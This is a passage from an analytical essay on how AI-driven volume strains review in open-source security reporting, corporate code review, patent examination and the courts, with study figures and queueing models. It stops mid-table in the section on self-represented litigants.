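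A ban on AI-assisted reports would have kept this one out. By October, it would also have effectively closed the reporting form, because all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months involved AI to some extent, as Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop*. He argues that refusing reports of real vulnerabilities because of how someone found them would betray curl's users.

In his February talk, Stenberg credited AI with finding more than 100 bugs, but he was describing tools that the project itself worked with, not reports sent through its public form. By May, such tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes. curl could have banned AI from the public form and kept most of that benefit, but it would have lost the findings of outsiders who had better tools or more time.

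A cap on reports per person would have delayed useful findings, because some of the most useful senders report in bulk. After the September discovery, curl enrolled in Anthropic's scanning programme, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Under a limit like arXiv's two a month, submitting them would have taken nearly two years. Stenberg instead passed them to the team over several days.

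Bulk senders differ greatly in how much they leave for curl to sort out.

| Source of findings | Findings | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| Engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 | 1 within about a week |
| AISLE, August 2026 (company's figures) | 29 | 24 |
| Anthropic's scanning programme, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

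The Trail of Bits figure comes from *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that 36 of the 45 findings in November were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. Another had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. He concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too readily classified issues as vulnerabilities. He may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

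AISLE's much higher share is probably due in part to the people who work with its software, since Stenberg praised the "team of skilled humans" behind its findings. The comparison is imperfect because AISLE searched the code before the November scan, when there was more left to find, and curl had since raised its bar for minor flaws. Still, it suggests that curl could gain more by choosing senders who check their own work than by making everyone submit less. To do that, curl would need to know the senders, and most of them have never reported anything to it before.

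### Other projects

Other projects have changed their rules too. *The slop is out of the bottle*, a company blog post by Momentic, reports that the drawing tool tldraw and the terminal program Ghostty have restricted who can open issues, but it gives no figures. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing software HAProxy, says in a comment quoted by Elektroniktidningen that projects are gradually giving up embargoes, the periods in which developers keep a flaw secret while they fix it. He argues that secrecy achieves little when anyone with a common AI tool can find the same flaw the next day.

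Companies with paid security staff are short of time too. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery, in which nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees said they closed or postponed findings without fully verifying them for lack of time. ProjectDiscovery sells tools for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the result.

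The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, faces much larger numbers of AI-found bugs. Over ten days in October, OpenAI's automated search of the kernel produced 2,300 candidate bugs, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The system reproduced 1,700 of them and wrote 948 working attacks, using about $1.2 million in computing credits. Automatic reproduction set aside 600 candidates that kernel developers might otherwise have had to examine. That still left 1,700 from one company's search, while curl has handled well over a thousand vulnerability reports in its entire history. OpenAI says it is reporting the most critical bugs first and submitting patches, which the kernel's developers will also have to review.

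## Code review at a company that doubled its output

curl takes code and bug reports from anyone, but at most software companies employees write the code. A developer usually works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request. A colleague reviews the proposed change, may comment or ask for corrections, and approves it. Someone then merges the change into the main version. If it causes trouble, a developer can revert it, which means undoing it with another pull request.

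In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

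The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. How much of the increase came from AI is less certain. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, removed changes that affected everyone in a given month, and found a 1.46-fold gain at April 2026 levels of AI use. Estimates of the average effect since adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

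The study calls its results an "upper envelope" because conditions were favourable. The company was young and keen on AI, and it set no limit on spending for AI tools. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Much of the code was also new. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44%, but in older ones the estimate was 12% and could have been due to chance. Most companies should therefore expect a smaller gain, but not necessarily less damage to quality, since a company with weaker automated checks could suffer more damage from a smaller increase in output.

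### Who did the reviewing

The workforce grew too, so the company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

The company used AI to handle most of the additional review work. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

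| What human reviewers did | Per 100 pull requests before | Of the 310 that took their place |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. If reviewers had read twice as many changes with the same care, they would probably have found more to comment on, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

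Review also took longer. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. After the target was announced, labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than unlabelled ones of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but needed no more rounds of revision.

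Overall merge times improved in early 2026 because more changes bypassed careful review, which was still slower than before the surge. In 2025, the time from first commit (the first saved change) to merge rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of all pull requests, then fell again in early 2026. Among pull requests that got written comments from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, at least 114 at the peak, and still about 73 in 2026.

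### What the steady revert rate can show

Despite this, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only gradually, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general, not especially with repairs.

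The revert and repair figures are useful evidence, because both would probably have risen faster than other work if the new arrangements had let through many faults that quickly broke the product. The merge rate is much weaker evidence, because a company that relaxes its review can keep merging at the same rate whatever the quality of the code.

Reverts also miss many faults, because somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is better than patching it. Security flaws and confusing design can go unnoticed for months or years, and the data end in April 2026, when output was still climbing and much of the code was new. Rapid growth also makes the revert share look too low, because current reverts mostly undo changes merged earlier, when volume was smaller. Volume grew by an average of more than 8% a month, so if reverts came three months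 after the merge, their share of current pull requests would be about a fifth below the true rate.

The number of bug fixes gives more reason for doubt. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the study estimates that developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without it, but 2.6 times as many bug fixes and only 1.4 times as many reverts. AI may have made it easier to clear up old bugs, or developers may have been patching new faults instead of reverting the changes that caused them. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell which explanation was right. They also classified the work by its title, and AI tools may title the same work differently from people. Their check on follow-up repairs covers only fixes by the original author within two weeks, so it misses faults that a colleague repairs or a customer reports later.

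Human review clearly did not keep up. The study did not measure what AI review caught, so it is unclear whether AI review made up for the loss. The steady revert rate could mean that it did, or that human reviewers had never caught many serious faults. Tracing recorded failures back to the changes that caused them would help to decide between these explanations.

### From written code to software in use

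After code is merged, someone still has to package it into a release, and people have to want it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these later stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when undetected use of such tools was less common. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

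| Output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% increase in commits shrinks to a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The data fit best if the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Suppose that the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

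(θ/A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which a stage's output initially grows when its input grows by 1%. If θ is 0.5, doubling the input raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of input raises it by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, making even more of it achieves almost nothing unless people can also do more of the later work.

This suggests that work gets stuck where people put it together, judge it and decide to release it. But the study inferred these bottlenecks from the pattern of output and did not measure how long work waited for review. The steepest fall comes between lines and files, before a colleague would normally see the work, and wordy AI code may account for some of that fall. Review can help explain the later fall from 2.5 to 1.3, but so can a fixed release schedule, since a monthly release can contain twice as many changes and still count as one.

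Merged pull requests more than doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. Review limited the volume only briefly, because the company let more changes through without close human reading. The extra code's benefit to customers is unknown.

In the wider market, more software has not yet led to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Either way, faster review alone would not have turned all the extra code into software that people use.

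### How a faster draft can lengthen the queue

Errors that reviewers miss also create work. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, drafting with AI takes almost no human time, and a reviewer spends a fixed time checking each draft. The reviewer misses some errors, and the same team has to repair them later, which is called rework. The human time a task takes, T, is the checking time plus any time spent on rework.

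The waiting-time formula given earlier can be rewritten to show why rework matters so much. If λ tasks arrive per hour and the team does one hour of work per hour, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is

λ × (average of T²) / (2 × (1 − λ × average of T))

Squaring T gives long tasks extra weight. A long task holds up the queue longer, and a new task is also more likely to arrive during one.

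In one of their examples, a task done by hand takes an hour on average and varies little, so the average of T² is 1.1. With AI, the reviewer checks every draft for half an hour, and 15% of drafts have an error that escapes and takes, on average, another 2 hours 20 minutes to repair. The average task now takes only 51 minutes. But that 15% of tasks uses half of the team's working time, and the average of T² rises to about 1.63. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the waits are

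By hand: 0.5 × 1.1 / (2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 0.55 hours, or 33 minutes

With AI: 0.5 × 1.63 / (2 × (1 − 0.425)) = 0.71 hours, or about 42 minutes

So the average task takes 9 minutes less and waits 9 minutes longer. The outcome depends on how busy the team is.

| Tasks arriving in ten hours | Wait by hand | Wait with AI | Arrival to completion by hand | Arrival to completion with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
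| 5 | 33 min | 42 min | 93 min | 93 min |
| 7 | 77 min | 84 min | 137 min | 135 min |
| 9 | 297 min | 187 min | 357 min | 238 min |

With five or seven tasks, the longer wait roughly cancels the time saved, so AI makes little difference. Above about 7.6 tasks in ten hours, AI shortens the wait, because a nearly overloaded team gains a lot from any cut in its average task time. On these numbers, rework is a poor argument against giving AI to a busy team whose workload stays the same.

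But the company's target was meant to increase the workload. If the team in the example used AI to take on ten tasks instead of five every ten hours, the average wait would rise from 42 minutes to nearly five and a half hours. At twelve tasks, reviewing and rework would require 10.2 hours of work every ten hours, and the queue would grow without limit.

Besides skipping low-risk drafts, reviewers in a long queue have good reason to spend less time on the others. The first minutes of checking catch the easiest errors and later minutes catch fewer, so a sensible reviewer stops when another minute would prevent less loss than the delay would cause. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the best checking time for a draft as

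(1/κ) × ln(κ × K × π / θ)

where π is the apparent risk that the draft contains an error, K the loss if the error escapes, and κ the rate at which checking reduces the risk. Here θ stands for the cost of the delay that an hour of reviewing causes. If the result is negative, the reviewer skips the draft.

Suppose K is 10, κ is 2 per hour and a draft has a 20% risk of error. When θ is 1, the reviewer should spend about 42 minutes on it, which leaves a 5% risk. If congestion doubles θ, the best review time falls to about 21 minutes and the remaining risk is 10%. If θ doubles again, the draft is not worth checking.

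This reasoning holds only if K includes everyone's losses. When customers or another team deal with an escaped fault, the reviewer has less reason to look for it, and a target that counts merged pull requests adds a reason to approve. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI also looks cheaper than it is when a company doesn't measure repair work.

### What a company can change

arXiv and curl can limit each person's submissions but have no control over how many people submit. A company employs both the authors and the reviewers, and in this case its own target drove up the volume. It can move people from one job to the other or ask for less code.

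Hiring helps less than it may seem to, because new engineers usually write code as well as review it. At this company the average developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, while the median reviewer commented on about three a month. With reviewers working at their old pace, the company would have needed about twice as many of them to keep commenting on 39% of pull requests, and the added reviewers could not have written any code. A simpler option would be for existing engineers to spend some of the time AI saves them reviewing code. But the shortage may be of senior people who understand the system, and they are hard to hire or train quickly.

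AI reviewers can handle the volume, and a company can readily measure how good they are. Its experienced engineers could test them on a random sample of approved changes, and its failure records would show later problems. Good results inside a company may not carry over to a project like curl, though. Employees rarely try to sneak faults past a reviewer, but an attacker who learns which changes get little scrutiny can target those. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some inspections random in such settings.

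A company could also allow each developer only a few open pull requests at a time, as curl does with its contributors. In a steady queue, the average number of open items equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each stays open. A developer who opens 44 pull requests a month opens about two per working day, so if each stays open for two days, four are open at a time. With a limit of two, either reviews would have to take one day or the developer would have to open half as many pull requests. Developers who have reached their limit also have time to review other people's changes. Employees, unlike outside contributors, cannot get round the limit by opening new accounts, although they could put more changes into each pull request.

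Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues tested such a limit. It would conflict with a target for the number of merged pull requests. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

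## Patent offices, examination time and a proposal to cap incoming work

Unlike a company, which can tell its developers to write less code, a patent office has to take applications from anyone. Each application describes an invention in a long specification and ends with numbered claims that define what the applicant wants to own. Independent claims stand alone and are usually the broadest. Dependent claims add details to an earlier claim, and applicants use them as fallbacks in case the broad claim fails. An examiner reads the claims, searches earlier patents and publications for the same idea, and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. After a rejection, the applicant can argue or narrow the claims, and the examiner has to review the application again.

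US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, according to the legal scholars Frakes and Wasserman. The US office presumes that a new application meets the requirements for a patent, so to refuse it, an examiner has to find a reason and explain it. If the examiner runs out of time before doing so, the applicant gets a patent.

Patent offices have long kept records of who examined each application, how much time the examiner had and what they decided. Researchers can use these records to measure how the same examiners behave when they have less time per application. Nobody has been able to do this for reviewers at arXiv or curl.

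### Examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent and Trademark Office expects senior examiners to work faster. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the hours allowed per application by 10% to 15%, and examiners in the top grade get about half as long as those in the lowest. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this rule to test whether time pressure makes examiners more lenient. They compared how each examiner treated applications before and after successive promotions.

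After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average validity. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports effect sizes from data on 1.4 million applications. Examiners in grade GS-14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those in grade GS-7. The researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's grant rate by 19 percentage points. For the most senior examiners, doubling would only restore the hours that a beginner gets. For beginners, it would fall outside the range of the data, so that part of the estimate is less certain.

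Examiners' growing experience, rather than a shortage of time, could explain the extra grants. Written Description (2014), a blog whose author discussed the study at a conference, notes that Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. The study followed the same people over time, so strict examiners leaving and lenient ones staying cannot explain its result, but individual examiners may still have become more lenient with the years. Examiners who had only become better at recognising good applications should not grant weaker patents, so the lower validity of the extra grants fits a shortage of time better than growing skill. Complacency could produce a similar pattern.

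The US patent office's funding may also bias examiners towards granting patents. Wasserman told a Senate committee that examination fees cover less than half of what examination costs. The office makes up the difference with issuance and renewal fees, which it collects only on patents it grants. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office’s Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, which she wrote with Frakes, proposes more time for examiners, higher examination fees and a limit on repeat applications for the same invention. The higher fees and the limit would reduce the number of applications.

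### The December surge in Japan

It is less clear whether AI has added to the pressure on examiners. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) shows 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in either November 2025 (30,507) or December 2024. The increase of about 51,600 over December 2024 accounts for all of the year's 17% growth.

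Nearly all of the growth came from within Japan. Applications from abroad rose by only about 1,000 in 2025, according to the EU-Japan Centre.

The evidence that AI caused the surge is thin. Naito cites a March 2026 report in Nikkei xTECH, a Japanese technology publication, that linked the surge to companies using AI to cut the cost of drafting. The official statistics don't record a cause. If cheaper drafting had changed the habits of applicants in general, filings should have stayed high, but they fell back. The Japan Patent Office's *特許出願等統計速報* (2026), a later edition of the statistics, shows 20,776 applications in January, 22,505 in February and 34,437 in March, each within 3% of the same month a year earlier.

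A jump that disappears within a month looks more like a few applicants filing enormous batches, which they may well have drafted with AI. Loeb & Loeb's *An Explosion of GenAI Patent Filings* (2026) reports that one company, the Japanese technology group SoftBank, has published nearly 3,000 patent families (a family is a group of applications for one invention) on generative AI, almost all of them in 2025. But nothing ties SoftBank to the December surge, which was about 17 times as large. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so the applicants' names should become public around the middle of 2027.

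There is no sign of a general surge in patent applications in the United States either. IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026) reports that applications fell 9% in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019. But if that figure counts published applications, it mostly reflects filings from 2023 and 2024 and would miss a more recent rise.

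In Japan, most of the surge has yet to reach an examiner. The office examines an application only if someone requests it and pays, and applicants have three years to decide. In December, the office received 19,914 requests for examination, only 6% more than a year earlier. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* notes that waits for a first response from the office changed little in 2025, which is unsurprising given this delay.

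The fee for examination is 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim, or 178,000 yen for an application with ten claims. Whoever filed the December batches must decide whether each application is worth that much. In an ordinary year, the office receives about three examination requests for every four applications. At that rate, the surge would produce about 38,000 extra requests by the end of 2028, or two months of normal work. If the batches were mostly speculative, it would produce far fewer. Even an application that nobody pays to have examined creates some work once it is published, because examiners have to search it when they assess later inventions.

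### Fees and limits before AI

Patent offices already charge more for applications that look like more work to examine. The European Patent Office charges for each claim beyond 15 and each page beyond 35. The US office charges extra for more than 20 claims, more than three independent claims or more than 100 sheets. Charging for claims is reasonable, since a study by Harhoff and Wagner of more than 200,000 European applications, cited by Naito, found that those with more claims took longer to examine whatever the outcome.

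The number of claims fell after the European office introduced its fees for excess claims in 2008, but the breadth of protection held, according to a working paper by Lefebre, Debackere and Willekens that Naito cites. Applicants kept their broad claims and dropped some of the narrower ones. That is close to the ideal result for friction, since examiners had fewer claims to check and applicants lost little protection. Examination time may have fallen less than the number of claims did, though, because if a broad claim fails and no narrower one is ready to replace it, the applicant has to write one and the examiner has to read it.

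Applicants also move material to where fees are lower. Naito reports research by Dennis Crouch showing that specifications have grown longer for more than two decades under a fee schedule that charges for claims but in effect not for length. Advisers in Canada recommend merging several claims into one that lists alternatives. This lowers the fee, but the examiner still has to consider each alternative.

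A patent application with few claims can still take a lot of work to examine. Suppose each claim after the first in a list of ten refers to "any of the preceding claims". Claim 3 then has two possible versions, claim 4 has four and claim 10 has 256, so the ten claims cover 512 combinations. Patent lawyers call these "multi-multi" claims, because they refer to several claims that themselves refer to several others. Japan banned them in April 2022, partly to reduce examiners' work. The share of applications containing them fell from about 65% to about 2.6% by 2025, according to patents.jp's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026). Nearly all applicants evidently obeyed a clear rule about format, but these figures do not measure how many hours examiners saved.

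Limiting the number of claims outright was harder. In 2007 the US office adopted a rule that entitled each applicant to five independent claims and 25 in total. Opponents challenged it in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009, so nobody learned how applicants would have adapted to it.

### How Flow-by-Flow would work

Naito's Flow-by-Flow proposal combines pricing by countable features with a limit on submissions and a cap on review hours. It applies to patent offices, journals and other bodies where anyone can submit and errors do serious harm. Nobody judges a submission's quality before the review itself.

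Each submission first gets a score for how much work it is likely to cause. For a patent application, software would count features such as claims, pages and cited references, and divide each count by the median for that field. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the results and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights, the score is

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × max(1, x₃)^w₃

Suppose the median application has 15 claims, 40 pages and 20 references, and all the weights are 1. An application with three claims, ten pages and five references is below the median on all three measures, so it scores 1. An application with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references has 3.3 times the median number of claims, 3 times the pages and 4 times the references, which multiply to a score of 40.

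The formula multiplies the features because an examiner compares every claim with every reference, so doubling the number of each roughly quadruples the comparisons. The minimum of 1 stops applicants from offsetting an excess in one feature with a shortage in another. Without it, an application with ten times the median number of pages but a fifth of the median claims and references would score 0.4, less than an ordinary application.

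The weights make a large difference. If each were 0.5, the heavy application would score 6.3 instead of 40. An office could estimate the weights from its records of examination time, but nobody has yet checked whether such a score predicts that time. Naito would take the medians from a fixed period, ideally before generative AI, so that very long applications do not count as normal once they become common.

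The proposal then caps the hours that reviewers spend, for example at 100 a week for a team, and requires them to finish each review properly. An institution would set the cap by comparing workloads with error rates in its own records and staying below the point where errors start to rise. When an application is harder than its score indicated, the others wait longer, but reviewers don't have to rush. Promoted examiners in the US, by contrast, have to finish more applications in the same hours.

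The cap protects the reviewers but does not shorten the queue. If demand starts at 100 hours a week and grows by 30% a year, a team capped at 100 hours can handle 27% of demand after five years and 7% after ten. The institution therefore also has to control what enters the queue.

A submission goes straight into the queue if it scores below a threshold and comes from a submitter with a verified identity who is within a set number of submissions per period. Everything else takes a slower route, which Naito calls the exceedance pathway. In Naito's illustration, the submitter goes to an office, shows an identity document, waits, shows it again and receives a passcode for one submission. The wait is a base time multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, with a minimum ratio of 1. With a base time of two hours and a threshold of 5, the application that scored 40 would require a 16-hour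 wait, which the submitter could spread over several visits.

Naito uses the example of waiting rooms to prove that one mechanism can meet four requirements at once, but does not recommend putting people in them.

| Requirement for the slower route | Reason |
|---|---|
| It must not judge content | Software that judges content makes mistakes, and submitters learn to exploit them. People who judge content use up the hours that the cap protects. |
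| It must not take more of reviewers' time as more submissions use it | Otherwise the route has the same bottleneck as review itself. |
| The cost must be the time of an identified person | Without identity checks, submitters can open more accounts. A fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many others, but everyone has the same number of hours in a day. |
| Each submission must carry its own cost | If one payment or certificate covered many submissions, AI could again multiply them almost for free. |

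Claim fees meet all of these except the demand for personal time. China's approach breaks the rule against judging content, because officials have to decide which applications are "irregular", which roughly means they contain no real invention. Such applications made up about 10% of all filings in 2025, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026).

A company can pay people to wait, which weakens the case for requiring time instead of money. Naito accepts this but replies that the number of submissions would still depend on how many people the company could mobilise. However, at a wage of 3,000 yen an hour, a 16-hour wait costs 48,000 yen, which would add only about 14% to the 338,000 yen that Japan already charges to examine a 50-claim application. An inventor working alone might find it much harder to spare two days in a waiting room.

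Like a fee, waiting would mainly deter people from filing speculative applications in bulk. A thousand applications at 16 hours each would keep eight people busy for a year. By contrast, in one of Naito's examples, a submission is worth 10,000 to the submitter, wages are 30 an hour and the score is twice the threshold, so the base time would have to exceed 166 hours before the submitter gave up.

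### What the simulation assumes

Naito simulated how long load would stay within capacity if an institution only added reviewers, and how long it would do so with Flow-by-Flow as well. With more reviewers alone, the load after t years is

u × (1 + v)^t × (1 + l)^t

where u is the initial load as a share of capacity, v the yearly growth in submissions and l the yearly growth in the time each one takes. Under the full scheme it is

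u × min((1 + v)^t, 2) × (1 + l)^t × (1 − s × max(0, 1 − t/D))

because the limit on submissions stops volume from more than doubling, and the score initially removes a share s of the load. That effect shrinks to nothing over D years as applicants learn to get round the score. Naito also assumes that running the scheme takes money away from hiring, so capacity grows by 2% to 8% of its original level each year instead of 10% to 20%.

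The table applies these formulas with almost every assumption set to the middle of Naito's range: an initial load of 30%, growth of 18.5% in submissions and 25% in time per item, and a score that at first removes 72.5% of the load. The two Flow-by-Flow rows use the same assumptions except for how long the score's effect takes to fade. Load and capacity are multiples of the original capacity.

| Strategy | First year of overload | Load that year | Capacity that year |
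|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers only | 5 | 2.14 | 1.75 |
| Flow-by-Flow, effect fades over 27.5 years | 8 | 1.74 | 1.40 |
| Flow-by-Flow, effect fades over 5 years | 4 | 1.23 | 1.20 |

If applicants quickly learn to beat the score, the institution in this example does worse than if it had simply hired people, because it has fewer reviewers by then.

Naito ran the model 100,000 times with values drawn at random from the assumed ranges. The full scheme lasted longer than hiring alone in 91% of runs and gained a median of three years. But if the effect of the score faded within about six years, the scheme lasted longer in fewer than half the runs, no matter how strong the effect was at first.

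The 91% depends on ranges that Naito chose, so it is not the probability that the scheme would work. Nobody has tried the scheme, so there are no data on how much load the score would remove or for how long. Naito thinks applicants might get around it within a year or two, because a language model can easily shorten a specification to a given length while keeping its scope. The growth in time per submission is also a guess. In the runs where that growth was zero, the limit on submissions alone prevented overload for all 30 simulated years.

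Every run also starts with at least half of the reviewers' capacity free. An office whose examiners are already short of time would be overloaded from the start, so the scheme would ration examination there rather than postpone the need to ration it.

The limit on the number of submissions, which arXiv is now testing, depends on fewer guesses. In Naito's model, the limit never does worse than hiring alone if it takes no money from hiring. Where submissions grow by 50% to 100% a year, it lasts longer than hiring alone in about 80% of runs, with a median gain of three years. Naito therefore suggests that institutions start with this limit and the cap on hours, and add the score only if submissions become denser.

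None of the strategies removes the need to turn work away for long. After ten years, 82% of demand exceeds capacity in the median run with hiring alone, and 50% with the full scheme. After 20 years, both figures are over 90%.

### Who would pay for the delay

An honest application can be long because the invention is complicated, but its score would still mean a longer wait. Naito defends this as a way to ration scarce examination time, much as a congestion charge rations road space. Waiting in person would also be harder for people who are disabled, poor or far from an office. Naito suggests a maximum wait, hardship waivers and a version that people could complete remotely. These would help, but the remote version would also make it easier for applicants to hire others to wait for them, which would weaken the scheme.

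Delay is less damaging in patents than in many other fields. An applicant's legal rights usually depend on the filing date, which the scheme would protect, and Japanese applicants already often wait before requesting examination. But a start-up may need a granted patent to raise money, and its competitors need to know what they are allowed to make. World Trade Organization rules also require countries to grant intellectual property rights within a reasonable time. If only one country slowed applications, applicants might file elsewhere.

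Applicants could also split an application with 50 claims into five with ten claims each, which might all score close to 1 when the single application would not. The limit per submitter should prevent this, but a company could file through its subsidiaries unless the office traced who owned them, just as members of a lab can take turns uploading to arXiv.

AI tools might be a simpler answer. If software did part of the search for earlier inventions, examiners would have more time for the rest, and the US results suggest that they would then grant fewer bad patents. An office could test such a tool against examiners who are given plenty of time. Naito objects that faster review only postpones overload when submissions keep growing, but the delay can be long. If load grows by 3% a year, roughly the growth rate of Japanese filings before the surge, halving the time per application would delay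 overload by 23 years.

Naito's results support this reply where growth is slow. When submissions grew by no more than 5% a year, the full scheme outlasted hiring in slightly under half of the runs, and Naito concludes that such fields do not need limits on volume. Apart from December's burst in Japan, patent filings have so far looked like one of those fields. A few more bursts like it would change that, especially if applicants paid to have most of the applications examined.

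## Courts and AI-written filings

Patent applications can wait for years, but people in a lawsuit need a decision before they can move forward. When someone files a complaint or a motion (a request for a ruling), a clerk enters it in the record, the opponent usually has to reply, and a judge has to decide. A defendant who ignores even a weak complaint risks losing by default. Courts can dismiss a hopeless case early, but only after someone has read the complaint.

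Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man, sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge with a handwritten complaint, which a federal court dismissed within a month. Three months later, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, he returned with a typed complaint and 50 additional filings. The court dismissed the case again, but only after people had read, captioned and docketed every filing, according to Thubron in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*.

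Invented citations create extra work. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a chatbot can make up a convincing case name and reference in seconds. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to find out whether one exists is to look it up, as the researcher Damien Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A filer who skips that check saves a few minutes per citation, but the opponent and the judge may then each have to do it instead. A fake also takes longer to check than a real case, because the reader has to keep searching before concluding that it doesn't exist.

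The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT invented and made misleading statements to the court about them.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content made up by AI. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, attributed 885 of the US cases (59%) to people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) to lawyers.

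Courts went from issuing two or three such decisions a month to about five a day by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The database then held 1,459 cases. It has since grown by about 160 a month, which is still about five a day, so the steep rise seems to have ended. Straight Arrow's *Where does the most AI legal slop come from?* describes an analysis of the US entries by Laine AI, which sells legal drafting software. The analysis found 25 cases in the first quarter of 2025, 249 in the fourth, and 237 in the first quarter of 2026.

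The number of cases worldwide then fell in both the second and third quarters, according to Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026). If that is right, some of the recent additions to the database must be older decisions that were found late. In Canada, however, the number rose. A separate Canadian database has 104 decisions from 2025 and 146 from January to September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), so the monthly average increased from about nine to 16.

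A fake citation gets into Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, the court discusses it in more than a passing remark, and he learns of the decision. There may be nothing to record if the opponent spots the fake and the filer withdraws the document, or if the judge ignores the citation and rules on other grounds. Laine AI found 109 cases from North Dakota, which has about 1,700 lawyers, and only 59 from California. The company's founder thinks the gap probably reflects how visible the cases are, not how careless the lawyers are.

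Trends over time have the same weakness, because a fall in recorded cases could mean either that there are fewer fakes or that judges have stopped writing about them. The database also doesn't count AI-assisted filings without errors, so nobody can use it to calculate how often AI-assisted filers make this mistake.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

Court statistics are better evidence of how AI may be changing the workload. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. "Pro se" litigants are people who represent themselves.

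| Average number of new cases per quarter | Before ChatGPT's release | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
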